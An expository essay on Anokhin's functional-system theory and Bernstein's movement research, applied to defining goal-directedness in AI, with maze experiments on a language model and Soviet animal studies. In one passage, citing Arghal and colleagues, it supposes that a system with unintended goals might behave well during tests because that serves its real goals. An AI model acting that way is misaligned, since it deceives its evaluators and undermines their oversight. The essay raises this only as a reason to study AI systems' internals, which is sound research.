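# Russian physiological theories of anticipation and the definition of goal-directedness in AI

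## What does it mean to say that a system acts for a goal?

A system is goal-directed if it acts for the sake of some outcome. People readily attribute goals to one another and to animals, but are more hesitant to attribute them to machines. Two Soviet physiologists, Pyotr Anokhin (1898–1974) and Nikolai Bernstein (1896–1966), based an account of goal-directedness on the study of animal behaviour and human movement. They held that an animal acts for a goal when its nervous system models the result in advance and then compares what happens with that model. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether programs that nobody wrote line by line have goals, and how anyone could tell.

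### A program in a maze

A program moves through a maze on a grid, one square at a time, and ends on a marked target square. Someone watching would probably say it was trying to reach the target, but at least three mechanisms would produce the same moves. The program may have stored a route, such as two squares up, three right, one up. It may react to local cues, for instance by turning right wherever a wall blocks the way. Or it may hold an internal record of where the target is and choose each move because it leads closer to that square.

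Changing the maze can distinguish between these explanations when a successful run cannot. If the target is moved to another corner, the program with a stored route still goes to the old corner, which is now empty. The path of the program that turns right at walls still depends only on the walls. Only a program that records the target's position and updates that record will change course. If a corridor on the stored route is blocked, the first program runs into the obstacle, the second may or may not get through, and the third finds a detour if its record of the maze is good enough.

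The difference matters in practice for AI because developers test a system in some circumstances and then use it in others. Most current AI systems are trained networks, which are large collections of simple arithmetic units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units, example by example, until the outputs are right. A network's activations are the numbers its units produce while it processes a particular input. A policy is the rule, written out or only implicit in the network, that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each situation s. In one common form of training, the procedure gives the network's actions a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusts the connections so that high-scoring actions become more likely.

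Reward does not show which mechanism training has produced. If the target were in the top right corner of every training maze, a policy of heading for that corner would earn the same reward as a policy of heading for the target. The designer could tell which policy the network had learned only when the target was somewhere else.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the maze case with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received each grid as text, with every wall visible, and had to reach a goal square by moving up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to dense mazes. The researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal, all of which leave the task equally hard.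 They found no statistically significant change in performance. This is evidence against a habit tied to one layout, such as a preference for moving right, but it does not establish that the model planned a path to a represented target, since a crude rule like "take whichever step reduces the distance to the goal symbol" would work equally well on a rotated grid.

In another test, the researchers put a key in the grid with no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instruction. So a model can be drawn towards both the stated target and something that merely looks like a target in a single run.

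Arghal and colleagues give two further reasons not to rely on behaviour alone. A system that fails may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it. And a system whose goals differ from those its developers intended might behave well during a test because doing so serves its actual goals. Both are reasons to examine what goes on inside the system, which requires some idea of what to look for.

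### How can a result that has not happened yet guide an action?

The everyday explanation of the maze run is that the program turned left *in order to* reach the target. As a literal claim about causes, this is odd, because the program reaches the target after it turns, and a later event cannot cause an earlier one. The program may also never reach the target. A dog can dig for a bone that someone has already taken away, and then there is no future discovery of the bone that could cause the digging.

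Teleology is explanation by ends or purposes. The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in a Latin treatise of 1728, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). By the twentieth century, teleology had a poor reputation in science. In the short paper *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow blamed this chiefly on its association with causes that come after their effects. They argued that scientists had rightly rejected such causes, but had rejected the study of purpose along with them.

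"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" drew on engineering to bring back the idea of purpose. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The paper became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

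Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. They admit that this is vague, and they narrow it. A roulette wheel has no such final condition, and neither does a clock, although someone built the clock for a purpose. A target-seeking torpedo does have one. It steers by negative feedback, using signals from the target to detect how far off course it is and to reduce the error. If g is the final state and x(t) the state at time t, the difference g − x(t) governs the steering. They restrict the term "teleological" to behaviour controlled by an error of this kind.

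The error exists at the moment of steering, so no future event has to affect the present. The three men said that purpose, as they defined it, was independent of causality. They left causes out of their discussion and did not present this point about the error as a solution to the puzzle of causes. Still, the torpedo is an ordinary physical device whose present state determines what it does next, and its behavior is hard to describe without mentioning the target.

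The definition's treatment of fast movements causes trouble later. A snake strikes at a frog so quickly that no signal from the frog could arrive in time to correct the strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues classify this as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although in the same paragraph they write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They seem to reconcile the two claims by requiring signals from the goal at some time, if only before the movement starts.

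The other concerns goals that do not exist yet. A torpedo receives signals from a ship that is already in the water, but a carpenter starting on a table has no table to receive signals from. If an error steers the carpenter's work, the value g must come from somewhere else, and the obvious source is the carpenter's own nervous system. The 1943 paper comes close to this problem when it discusses prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, and so acts on a position the mouse has not reached. But the paper is deliberately limited to inputs and outputs, a method it calls behavioristic, and leaves internal organisation to what it calls functional analysis. It therefore does not address what in the cat does the predicting.

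In *Cognition as Systemogenesis*, Alexandrov (2015) uses Anokhin's "acceptor of the results of action" to explain how a future result can determine present activity. The acceptor is a model of the result that the animal forms before the result arrives. Because the model already exists when the animal acts, it can be a cause of the action. A model of a bone can also guide the dog's digging whether or not there is a bone. Alexandrov, whose Moscow laboratory works in Anokhin's tradition, concludes that this idea removed the contradiction between causal and teleological descriptions of behaviour. He is right about the timing, but experiments are needed to establish whether a particular animal contains such a model and whether the model guides its action or just accompanies it.

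Three approaches to goals in machines derive from these ideas or resemble them. Under the advance-model approach, a system has a goal if it represents a result beforehand and corrects its actions by comparing the actual result with that representation. This approach extends Anokhin's and Bernstein's accounts of nervous systems to trained networks. Under the behavioural approach, whether a system has a goal depends only on how well its actions serve some outcome. Under the intentional-stance approach, named after a strategy described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is a good way to predict it.

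### The reflex arc

Anokhin and Bernstein developed their ideas in opposition to Ivan Pavlov's theory, which had no obvious place for the result of an action. Pavlov (1849–1936) had won the Nobel Prize in 1904 for his work on digestion in dogs. *A historical perspective on learning* (Roby-Brami and Goasdoué, 2010) describes how he brought a salivary gland to the outside of a dog's body to collect and measure the saliva, and noticed that the dogs began to salivate before the food reached their mouths. Over years of experiments, he found that a neutral event that regularly coincided with feeding came to produce saliva on its own. Pavlov called this a conditioned reflex and hoped to explain all mental activity by it.

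A reflex arc is the path that a reflex takes through the body. A stimulus excites a receptor, and the excitation travels along sensory nerves to the centres of the nervous system, then along outgoing nerves to a muscle or gland, which acts. *The Theory of Functional Systems* (Sudakov, 1997) states three assumptions behind reflex theory: the stimulus has the leading role, excitation passes along the arc, and the action is the last stage, however complex the reflex. The third assumption matters here because it means the arc is complete once the saliva flows or the leg lifts, whether or not the food then arrives or the leg clears the obstacle.

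In the maze, a program built on this plan would be a series of local reactions, each producing the stimulus for the next. It could be very successful, but it could not detect that a sequence of moves had failed to reach the target unless the failure happened to produce a new stimulus that triggered its own reaction. Sudakov, who directed the Moscow institute named after Anokhin, thinks the reflex theory could not explain the fact that animals overcome one obstacle after another, find ways to correct their mistakes, and carry on until they get a particular result.

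This account comes from one of Anokhin's heirs and needs some balancing. Pavlov knew that results matter for learning. A signal becomes a conditioned stimulus only if food follows it, so the consequence of one trial changes the arc for later trials, even though it plays no part in the action already under way. Sudakov himself reports that Pavlov also found several things that did not fit well with the simple arc. Dogs that had eaten their fill did not acquire feeding reflexes. When a dog had learned a fixed sequence of different stimuli, such as a light, a touch and a sound, and the experimenter then used the light in every position, the dog responded at each position as it had to the original stimulus there. Something stored in the dog, rather than the light, determined how much saliva it produced. Pavlov said outright that the activity of the apes he studied in his last years "cannot be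 called a conditioned reflex".

### Anokhin and Bernstein

After fighting on the Red side in the Russian Civil War, Anokhin moved to Petrograd in 1921 to study under the neurologist Vladimir Bekhterev. *P. K. Anokhin is the founder of theory of functional systems* (Lapkin, Kiryushin and Kozeevskaya, 2018) dates his entry into Pavlov's laboratory to 1922. In 1930 he took over the physiology department of the medical faculty in Nizhny Novgorod, where he began experiments in which he suddenly replaced the food an animal had learned to expect with something else. By 1935 he had published a first definition of the functional system, his name for a temporary organisation of brain and body that produces one useful result. That year, eight years before the American paper on purpose, he also introduced a term for sensory signals that report the result of an action back to the nervous system. He later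 called these signals return afferentation.

Bernstein worked outside Pavlov's school. He trained as a doctor and in the early 1920s joined Moscow's Central Institute of Labour, where he recorded workers' movements in fine detail. He found that the movements varied from one repetition to the next. Roby-Brami and Goasdoué trace his theory of how the nervous system coordinates movement to this observation. It led him to ask how an action achieves its goal, whereas a follower of Pavlov would have asked how reflexes link into a chain. From the 1930s he headed biomechanics laboratories in Moscow's institutes of physical culture.

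By 1936 Bernstein had a book against the Pavlovian view in proof. It criticized Pavlov's own work less than a pupil's attempt to extend it to thought and language. The book was not published until 2003, and historians disagree about why. Roby-Brami and Goasdoué write that Pavlov died in 1936 and that Bernstein would not argue with a man who could no longer answer. Loosch (2012) writes that Bernstein withdrew the book in response to the first signs of the Stalinist terror. He may have had both motives.

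After the war, the dispute over reflexes became a matter of state policy. The Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Medical Sciences held a joint meeting in Moscow from 28 June to 4 July 1950, known as the Pavlov Session. According to *The Pavlovian interpretation of speech and aphasia*, Stalin and Yuri Zhdanov, the head of the Party's science section, personally directed the session, and its purpose was to bring Soviet physiology back to Pavlovian principles. Speakers accused Anokhin of "revision" of Pavlov's teaching. *P. K. Anokhin's answer to E. A. Asratyan's review* (Sherstnev, 2021) records that he lost the directorship of the Institute of Physiology and his seat on the presidium of the Academy of Medical Sciences, and went to teach at the medical institute in Ryazan. He was back in Moscow by 1952. Anokhin received the Lenin Prize in 1972 for a book that the physiologist Ezras Asratyan,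 one of his accusers, had reviewed, still calling the functional system a danger to Pavlov's doctrine.

Bernstein's fall was steeper. He won the Stalin Prize in 1947 for his main book on the construction of movement. Two years later, during an antisemitic campaign, he was accused of violating Party principles, and in 1950 he lost his post and his laboratory. He kept writing at home and returned to institutional work only after Stalin's death in 1953.

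These events affect how to read the texts, though they are not evidence of whether either man was right. Anokhin had been Pavlov's pupil, and his followers present the functional system as a development of Pavlov's teaching. In his last paper, a set of points for a symposium at the International Congress of Psychology in Moscow in August 1966, Bernstein wrote that science must now reject the classical conception of the reflex as "only a first rough approximation to reality". He also replaced the open arc with a closed ring, in which sensory signals continually adjust the movement to its goal. Meijer and Bongaardt (1998), in *Bernstein's Last Paper*, note that Anokhin organised the symposium and that Bernstein died just before it met.

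## How does Anokhin's functional system produce an action aimed at a result?

Anokhin illustrated his theory with grasping a pitcher of water. A thirsty person sees the pitcher, reaches for it, closes a hand round it and feels that it is full. A reflex arc would end when the hand closes, but Anokhin's functional system continues until signals from the hand and eyes match a model of the grasped pitcher that the brain formed beforehand. Its stages are afferent synthesis, decision, formation of the acceptor (the model), action programme, action, return afferentation (the signals from the hand and eyes) and comparison.

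### Afferent synthesis and decision

Afferent signals travel to the central nervous system, and efferent signals travel from it to muscles and glands. In afferent synthesis, the brain combines a need, memory, the surroundings and a trigger before it selects an action. In the pitcher example, the need is thirst, and memory holds earlier occasions of drinking. The surroundings include the table, the distance to the pitcher and the other people in the room. The trigger is whatever sets off the action at that moment, such as a host's invitation to drink. Anokhin held that the brain cannot send commands for the action to the muscles until this stage is complete.

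Anokhin's evidence that the trigger alone does not determine the action came partly from a 1937 experiment by his colleague Laptev. Laptev rang the same bell for a dog in the same chamber, followed by food in the morning and a painful electric shock in the evening. The dog learned to respond to the bell with feeding reactions in the morning and defensive ones in the evening, and it sat quietly between rings. Neither the bell nor the chamber can explain the difference. Anokhin concluded that the time of day prepared one reaction or the other and that the bell released it. The experiment shows that dogs combine a signal with its context. It gives weaker support for a separate stage of synthesis, because a reflex theorist could treat "bell in the morning" as a single compound stimulus.

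Another colleague, Shumilina, trained dogs in a stand with a feeding trough on each side, where one signal meant food on the left and another food on the right. Intact dogs sat in the middle and waited. After Shumilina removed their frontal lobes, they ran from trough to trough for the whole session and stopped only to eat. Dogs that had only ever used one trough sat still after the same operation, so general restlessness does not explain the running. They too began to run after a single feeding from the other trough. Anokhin took this to mean that the frontal lobes help to combine the surroundings with the trigger, so that the sight of two troughs alone does not set off a movement.

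In the early 1960s, Anokhin's theory had no separate decision stage, and the synthesis led straight to the acceptor. Zilov (1975), in *The Functional System Theory of an Organism and Its Application*, describes the later version, in which a decision removes surplus degrees of freedom, meaning the many independent ways the parts of the body could act. The thirsty person could use either hand, stand up or stay seated, or ask someone else to pour. The decision reduces the combined information to one result to achieve and a much smaller set of ways to achieve it.

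How the brain makes this selection is the least developed part of the theory, which describes in much more detail how an animal then pursues the result. According to Zilov, the brain evaluates possible results during the synthesis "with the aid of some mechanism we have yet to study".

### The acceptor

The next stage uses the selected result and the traces of past experience to form a pattern of expected signals. For the pitcher, the pattern includes touch signals for its shape and surface, signals for its temperature, and signals from muscles and joints for its weight, which shows that it contains water. It also includes the sight of the hand moving towards the pitcher. The full set reaches the brain only when the hand grasps the pitcher. The acceptor is an excitation in the brain that corresponds to these signals before they arrive. Anokhin identified its appearance with what psychologists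 call an intention or aim.

Anokhin used association to explain how a brain could anticipate the end of a sequence of events. Suppose an animal repeatedly meets events a, b, c and d in that order, and d is food. Each event leaves a trace in the brain, and the traces become linked. After enough repetitions, event a alone excites the whole chain as far as d, much faster than the events unfold. The brain then holds a trace of the signals from the food seconds before the food arrives.

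This mechanism is modest, which is a point in its favour, but it builds the acceptor from past experience. It suits a person who has picked up many pitchers better than a carpenter building a table to a new design, because no earlier table has left exactly the right traces. The carpenter's brain would have to combine traces from different tables, and Anokhin's chain of linked events does not explain how.

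Anokhin claimed that the acceptor forms immediately after the synthesis, well before the action and even the commands for it. His follower Sudakov has it form at the same time as the effector action, the outgoing part of the system. Zilov, another follower, includes in it copies of the commands that the brain sends to the muscles, so it cannot be complete before those commands exist. The disagreement matters little, because a comparison requires only that the model exist before the signals from the result arrive.

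The model must also last until the brain learns of the result. Zilov reports that copies of the commands reach the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brain stem, which may keep the relevant circuits active until then. That could work for a reach that takes a second. But he also writes that years may pass between setting a goal and attaining it, and a continuously active circuit could not plausibly store an intention for that long.

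### The action programme

The decision also leads to a programme of commands that go to much more of the body than the arm. Anokhin's colleague Shidlovsky recorded the breathing and circulation of dogs that had learned a signal for food. The food either came right to the dog's muzzle or the dog had to get past a small obstacle to reach it. The signal produced a strong rise in breathing and circulation only when the dog would have to get past the obstacle.

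Posture works in a similar way. A dog that has learned to lift a hind leg at a signal first shifts its weight onto the other three. Anokhin remarked that without this shift it would fall like a bronze statuette with a broken leg. After his laboratory removed the sensorimotor cortex on both sides, the dog still shifted its weight at the signal but no longer lifted the leg. One programme therefore draws on several levels of the nervous system. A person reaching across a table for a full pitcher also has to brace the trunk against the coming load.

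These preparations anticipate the effort the action will require, whereas the acceptor is a model of the action's result. An animal could prepare for the effort without modelling the result, so a racing heart before an obstacle is not evidence of an acceptor. The programme then produces the action, which changes the situation so that the hand is now round the pitcher.

### Return afferentation

Anokhin came to the idea of return afferentation by studying how animals recover a function after an operation that cross-connects their nerves. He concluded that the nervous system could replace the old functional system with a new one only if it constantly received signals about what its commands achieved.

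He distinguished these signals sharply from proprioception, the sense of the position and tension of muscles and joints. Proprioception helps to regulate a movement in progress, but the same movement can end in different results. A hand may make the same movement to pick up a knife as to pick up a fork. Proprioception can register how far the fingers have closed, but the person needs touch and sight to know which of the two the hand is holding.

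Proprioception can inform the brain of a result, so Anokhin overstated his distinction when he wrote that it never could. In his own example, muscle signals convey the weight of the pitcher, which is part of the result. Whether a signal is return afferentation depends on how it is used, not on which sense organ it comes from. Zilov makes this point about vision, where a signal may be a trigger, information about the surroundings, or feedback about a result. Similarly, for a dancer trying to hold a pose, muscle sense would be return afferentation. An experimenter therefore has to know or guess which result the animal is trying to achieve, because tracing nerves from a particular organ cannot identify return afferentation.

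### Match and mismatch

In the last stage the acceptor and the return signals enter a comparison, and what leaves it is either an end to the action or a new attempt. Zilov (1975), in *The Anokhin Theory of the Functional System*, gives the steps in order. If P stands for the expected signals and F for the signals that actually return, they are:

1. Combine need, memory, surroundings and trigger.
2. Select one result and one way of achieving it.
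3. Form the acceptor P, the pattern of signals that this result should produce.
4. Send out the commands and act.
5. Receive the return signals F.
6. If F matches P, stop the action. This stage of behaviour is over and the next one can begin.
7. If F does not match P, start an orienting reaction, gather new information and go back to step 1.

Suppose the pitcher turns out to be empty. Its look and feel match the acceptor, but its weight does not. The person stops and looks inside, and what they see enters a new synthesis, which may lead them to fill the pitcher or reach for another one. Anokhin pointed out that nothing has gone wrong according to reflex theory, since the stimulus, the nervous centre and the action were all in order. He looked for the corresponding reaction in animals in his food-replacement experiments.

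In Anokhin's rule, a mismatch starts a search and the new synthesis produces the correction, whereas the torpedo in the 1943 paper steers to reduce its error directly. Anokhin's rule fits the pitcher case because the missing weight does not indicate which way to move the hand. It also fits the snake that strikes too fast to correct its movement on the way. The snake's brain can compare the outcome with the acceptor after the strike, and a miss can lead to a second attempt.

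The rule is flexible, but it leaves several details unspecified. Anokhin wrote only that the new return signals usually correspond more closely to the acceptor, without explaining what makes the second attempt better than the first. He also required the two sets of signals to match exactly, but no two grasps of a pitcher feel quite the same, so any working version must tolerate small differences. The seven steps also include no condition under which an animal gives up.

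His successors also changed the timing of the evaluation. Sudakov describes it as continuing throughout the behaviour and covering intermediate results. In *Физиологические механизмы предвидения будущего результата целенаправленного поведения*, S. K. Sudakov (2019), a namesake at the same institute, likewise describes a constant comparison between what the animal has done and the signals it had predicted. If the comparison is constant, the person can notice during the reach that someone has moved the pitcher.

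The sources also differ over what stays fixed from one attempt to the next. In Anokhin's version, the cycle continues until the return signals match the acceptor already established, so a person with an empty pitcher keeps trying to hold a full one. Sudakov writes that after a mismatch the animal makes a new decision, aimed at a new result that would meet the same need. The person may then drink from the tap instead. Sudakov's version is closer to how thirsty people behave, but it makes the acceptor a model for a single attempt, and something else has to connect one attempt to the next.

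### Needs and the hierarchy of results

Anokhin treated the intention to grasp the pitcher as one in a series that ends when the person's thirst is gone and the osmotic pressure of the blood has fallen. (Osmotic pressure rises when the blood contains too little water for its dissolved substances.) In his account, this final result could link the intentions, so a person can abandon the model of a full pitcher and still keep the model of having drunk.

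Alexandrov describes all behaviour as a continuum of results, in which evaluating the result of one act is part of organising the next. Sudakov distinguishes two ways of arranging results. In a chain, one completed result leads to the next, as when a conveyor worker finishes one operation and starts a similar one. In a hierarchy, a person delays the final result while solving intermediate problems, as an engineer does when designing a device. In Zilov's account, the levels of a hierarchy connect only through their results. For example, drinking depends on having grasped the pitcher, but not on which hand holds it.

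Anokhin grouped parts of the body by the result they produce together, rather than by structure, as anatomists do when they assign the heart and blood vessels to the circulatory system. The arm, eyes, trunk and lungs belong to one functional system while the person reaches for the pitcher, and can join other systems afterwards. The same organ can serve several systems. In Sudakov's example, the kidneys remove waste and also help to regulate the body's acidity, osmotic pressure and temperature. Within a system, one part can often make up for another.

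In this tradition, however, the word "result" can mean either the actual result or the model of it. When Zilov writes that a result reorganises the system through feedback, he means an actual result, but on a first attempt only the model can organise the parts. The dog digging for a bone that is no longer there has a model of the result, but the actual result cannot occur.

A bodily need determines which results are worth having. According to Sudakov, a need arises when some quantity in the body departs from the level that normal metabolism requires. When several needs arise at once, the one that matters most for survival organises behaviour until the animal satisfies it, and then the next most important need takes over. Sudakov took this principle from the physiologist Ukhtomsky, who called the ruling state the dominant.

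A need can rouse an animal to act, but memory and surroundings have to direct the action. Zilov passed a current through the lateral hypothalamus, a brain region sensitive to chemical changes in the blood, in rabbits that had already eaten their fill. The rabbits became alert, then searched, and then ate. Zilov also quotes the nineteenth-century physiologist Sechenov, who observed that hunger can get an animal to its feet but cannot direct its movements. A thirsty person might go to a pitcher, a tap or a stream, so a need is not yet a goal.

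Zilov thought that needs also separated living things from machines. He argued that a machine's goal comes from outside it, whereas even the simplest living system determines from its own internal processes which result it requires. The contrast is less sharp than he made it, because an animal's need for water was set by evolution, much as a designer might set it, and the animal only has to find a result that meets the need. Anokhin's theory has also been used in engineering. Red'ko, Prokhorov and Burtsev's *Theory of Functional Systems, Adaptive Critics and Neural Networks* bases a control scheme for a simulated animal on it.

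### Blood pressure and metabolism

Sudakov applied the theory beyond actions, to metabolism, the regulation of the blood, animal populations and human societies. One of his functional systems regulates blood pressure. Zilov explains that when the pressure rises, receptors in the walls of the blood vessels send signals to the brain stem, the heart slows and the body produces more urine. When the pressure falls, opposing mechanisms raise it again. Blood pressure is thus a controlled variable, a quantity that the body holds near some value by compensating for disturbances. The compensation has limits. When Zilov's laboratory continuously stimulated a fear-producing area in rabbits' brains for hours, their blood pressure jumped by 30 to 40 millimetres of mercury, fell back during the first hour, and later rose again and stayed high.

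Metabolic systems are simpler still. The end product of a chemical reaction can slow down or speed up that reaction, and Sudakov counts this as a functional system with a useful result. He writes that all functional systems have the same central stages, from afferent synthesis to the acceptor, but also that metabolic systems have no central stages. If the second statement is true, as the chemistry suggests, some functional systems have no acceptor.

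If every functional system has a goal, then a chemical reaction can have one without any model, so an advance model is not what gives a system a goal. If a goal does require an advance model, then metabolic systems have no goals. Sudakov's usage is closer to the second view, since among the systems that regulate the body he speaks of goal-directed behaviour only where the animal has to act on its surroundings, for instance to find food.

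Blood pressure is harder to classify, because the brain helps regulate it and it returns to a set level. Unlike an acceptor, that level is always present, whereas the acceptor for the pitcher formed when thirst, a pitcher and memories came together. The regulation can also work without predicting the signals that a particular action will produce. If every stored value with a comparator counted as an advance model, a thermostat would have one, and Anokhin's theory would add little to the American definition of 1943. The claim remains significant only under a stricter condition, which Sudakov did not set: the system must build the model for the occasion, and the model must concern the result of a particular action.

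Even under the stricter condition, some cases remain unclear. Sudakov writes that in digestion each result, such as swallowing, sets up a mechanism that anticipates the next result and then evaluates it by nervous and chemical signals. If he means this literally, digestion in the stomach may also meet the condition, although few people would say that a stomach has a goal. If he means only that each stage creates the conditions for the next, there is no model and no comparison. To decide between these readings, researchers would need to change what the stomach receives after swallowing and look for a reaction to the mismatch.

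## Do Anokhin's experiments show a goal or only an expectation?

Anokhin's main evidence for the acceptor came from animals whose familiar action suddenly had an unfamiliar result. They reacted with surprise, so they must have predicted a different result. He took the same reaction as evidence that they were aiming for the result they predicted. But an animal can predict a result without acting to bring it about, as commuters do when they expect a traffic jam on the way to work.

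### Meat in place of bread

Anokhin and his colleague Strezh published the basic experiment in 1933. Anokhin described it in English at a 1959 symposium in Montevideo, whose proceedings were published in *Brain Mechanisms and Learning* (CIOMS, 1961). The dog stood between two feeding troughs, as in Shumilina's experiments. One tone signalled 20 grams of dry bread on the right, and another signalled the same amount on the left. Training continued until the dog always ran to the correct side soon after each tone and waited there for the bread.

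On the day of the test, the experimenters put dried meat instead of bread in one of the plates on the left. The dog heard the usual tone and ran left. Anokhin had reasoned that the look, smell and taste of meat would not fit an acceptor formed for bread, so the dog would show an orienting reaction, the alert searching response to something unexpected. The dog showed this reaction, then ate actively. When it got bread in place of meat, the orienting reaction delayed its eating, and it might refuse the bread. In a substitution test like this, the experimenter replaces the usual result of an action and watches for a reaction to the mismatch.

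In another version, a flash of light had always meant food on the right, and a tone meant food on the left. The experimenters then gave the food on the left after the flash. The dog often failed to take it. It looked from one trough to the other for a long time, its breathing shifted strongly towards inhalation, and it began to eat only after a long delay. Anokhin argued that only a mismatch could explain this, because the food mattered equally to the dog on either side and the troughs were equally far away.

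He also described a version for children. A child sees a treat go into a puzzle box and learns to get it out. When the experimenter secretly puts in a different treat, the child is surprised on opening the box, and may examine it from all sides or shake it, hoping to get the expected treat.

Anokhin's account gives no number of dogs or trials, no measure of how long the orienting reaction lasted, and no comparison group. It also does not explain how the dogs came to expect meat before they got bread. A dog that has had meat once after months of bread may react differently from a dog that has always had meat.

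Even if the reaction was reliable, the dog might have been responding to novelty. Meat had never been in that trough, and a dog may investigate any new object. A better control would use a dog that often found both foods in the same trough, bread after one tone and meat after another. Meat after the bread tone would then be unexpected but not new. The wrong-side version comes close to this control, since the dog had often eaten from the left trough, though never after a flash.

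A second problem is that the dog reacted after it found the meat, so the sight of the trough could have called up a memory of bread at that moment, with no model of bread in the dog's brain while it ran. Anokhin used recordings of brain waves to show that the preparation comes earlier. In a resting brain, the cortex at the back of the head produces a regular electrical rhythm, which light disrupts. Several laboratories had found that if a sound repeatedly precedes a light by a few seconds, the sound comes to disrupt the rhythm before the light appears. Anokhin's laboratory used a fixed sequence of bell, light and siren. When a bell took the place of the light, it disrupted the rhythm as the light would have, although a sound in its usual place 15 seconds earlier had not. When the experimenters left out all three signals, the disruption still appeared at the point where the light was due.

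The cortex therefore does prepare for a stimulus in advance, but these recordings do not show what it is preparing for. Anokhin himself cited work in which some cortical cells were active and others inhibited while the overall rhythm was disrupted, so the disruption cannot identify a model of a light, let alone a model of bread. The subject's actions also did not cause the light. The food experiments show what the dog compared the meat with, but not when the comparison pattern formed. Showing both the content and the timing would require a recording from the dog's brain during the run that differs according to whether the dog expects bread or meat, and Anokhin described no such recording.

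### Predicting bread and wanting bread

Even if better experiments showed that the dog runs left with a model of bread already in its brain, bread might not be its goal. If it were, the meat would be a failure, and by Anokhin's rule the dog should gather new information and try again until the signals matched. Instead, it eats the meat. The mismatch measures how wrong the dog's prediction was, not how good or bad the result is for the dog.

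A standard measure of an animal's surprise at an outcome o is −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability the animal gave o beforehand. Surprise is large when the outcome was improbable. The formula does not include how much the animal values o, so a dog that was almost certain of bread would be equally surprised by sawdust and by meat if it had thought them equally unlikely.

The wrong-side version separates prediction from success even more clearly. The dog was hungry, and its usual food appeared within reach. The food would have satisfied its hunger, but the result did not match the acceptor. If the acceptor defined the dog's goal, the goal would have to be food in the right-hand trough specifically, which is implausible for a hungry dog.

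The dog's refusal of bread is better evidence that it wanted the meat. A hungry dog that refuses food it would normally eat is comparing the bread with the meat it expected, and it evidently prefers the meat. But the dog may not have run to the trough because of that preference. It could have run there out of habit when it heard the tone, and compared the foods only when it arrived.

The American psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh had reported a similar refusal in monkeys in 1928. He let a monkey watch him put banana under one of two cups, then replaced the banana with lettuce out of its sight. The monkey went to the correct cup and reached for the food, but stopped when it saw the lettuce. It left the lettuce, searched in and around the cup, and sometimes shrieked at the people in the room. When it had seen him put lettuce under the cup, it ate the lettuce.

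In the lettuce trials, the monkey accepted lettuce when it expected lettuce, a control that Anokhin's description lacks. The monkey had also seen the banana go under the cup moments earlier, so its expectation was about a particular piece of food and did not come only from a long routine. Its search suggests that it still wanted the banana, although an animal might also search to find out what has happened. One way to test this would be to feed the monkey as much banana as it would eat while the cup was still covered. It should then search less if it searches because it wants banana, but just as much as before if it searches only because it is surprised.

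An animal can hesitate to take food it prefers when it expected something else. In *Too Good to Be True*, two rhesus monkeys saw a food pellet on display and then received a marshmallow, which they liked better. They took longer to accept it and turned their heads and eyes away from it. They generally responded faster when a marshmallow was both displayed and delivered, so they had not lost their appetite for marshmallows. Anokhin's dogs ate the better food, while these monkeys avoided it, so an experimenter cannot infer an animal's preference from its reaction to a mismatch between expected and actual food.

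### What need adds to the acceptor

Anokhin thought the acceptor predicted a particular kind of result, one that a need such as hunger helps to select. The dog in the stand may predict many things, including the feel of the floor under its feet, but only the food meets its need. The theory can therefore distinguish a goal from other expectations. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* gives a similar modern definition of a goal as the internal representation of an outcome that the animal has chosen as its target because of the outcome's motivational value. By that definition, the acceptor is the representation, and the need gives the outcome its value.

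The experiments, however, did not test whether need selects the result. Anokhin wrote in his Montevideo paper that he was deliberately leaving out the influences that give rise to the intention, and the experimenters did not vary the dog's hunger in any of the food substitutions he described. The dogs' behaviour is therefore equally consistent with need having selected the result and with a tone that triggers a run and calls up a memory of bread.

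Later work at the Moscow institute named after Anokhin made value part of the acceptor. S. K. Sudakov observes that his predecessors had treated the acceptor only as a device for assessing the properties of a result, and he divides it into two components. The informational component is Anokhin's original acceptor. The other component, which he calls anticipatory reinforcement, is a pleasant or unpleasant state that arises before the result and depends on how much the result matters to the animal and how likely the animal is to achieve it.

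According to Sudakov, anticipation is pleasant when the animal puts its chance of success above 50 per cent and anxious when it puts it below. He links the pleasant state to the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and the anxious state to overactivity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Both states feed back to afferent synthesis and strengthen the motivation that started the behaviour. When the result arrives and matches the informational component, actual reinforcement replaces the anticipation, the motivation subsides and the behaviour stops.

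Sudakov borrows the idea of combining need and probability from the physiologist Pavel Simonov. In Simonov's formula, the strength of an emotion is the strength of the need multiplied by the difference between the information the animal has about how to satisfy the need and the information it requires. The emotion is positive when the animal has more than it requires. (Sudakov prints the two information terms in the opposite order, which reverses the sign, but he describes their effect in this way.)

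This change fills the gap in Anokhin's theory, since a predicted result now matters to the animal in proportion to its importance. The details are much less secure, because Sudakov cites no experiment for the 50 per cent threshold. It also seems implausible as a general rule, since a predator that catches its prey on one chase in five would have to hunt in constant anxiety. Sudakov also reinterprets other researchers' recordings from monkeys, in which dopamine cells were very active early in learning, when the monkeys made many errors, and much less active once the behaviour was nearly automatic. Those researchers concluded that the cells signal errors, but Sudakov thinks they signal pleasant anticipation, which is present when success is likely but not certain. The recordings alone do not show which interpretation is right.

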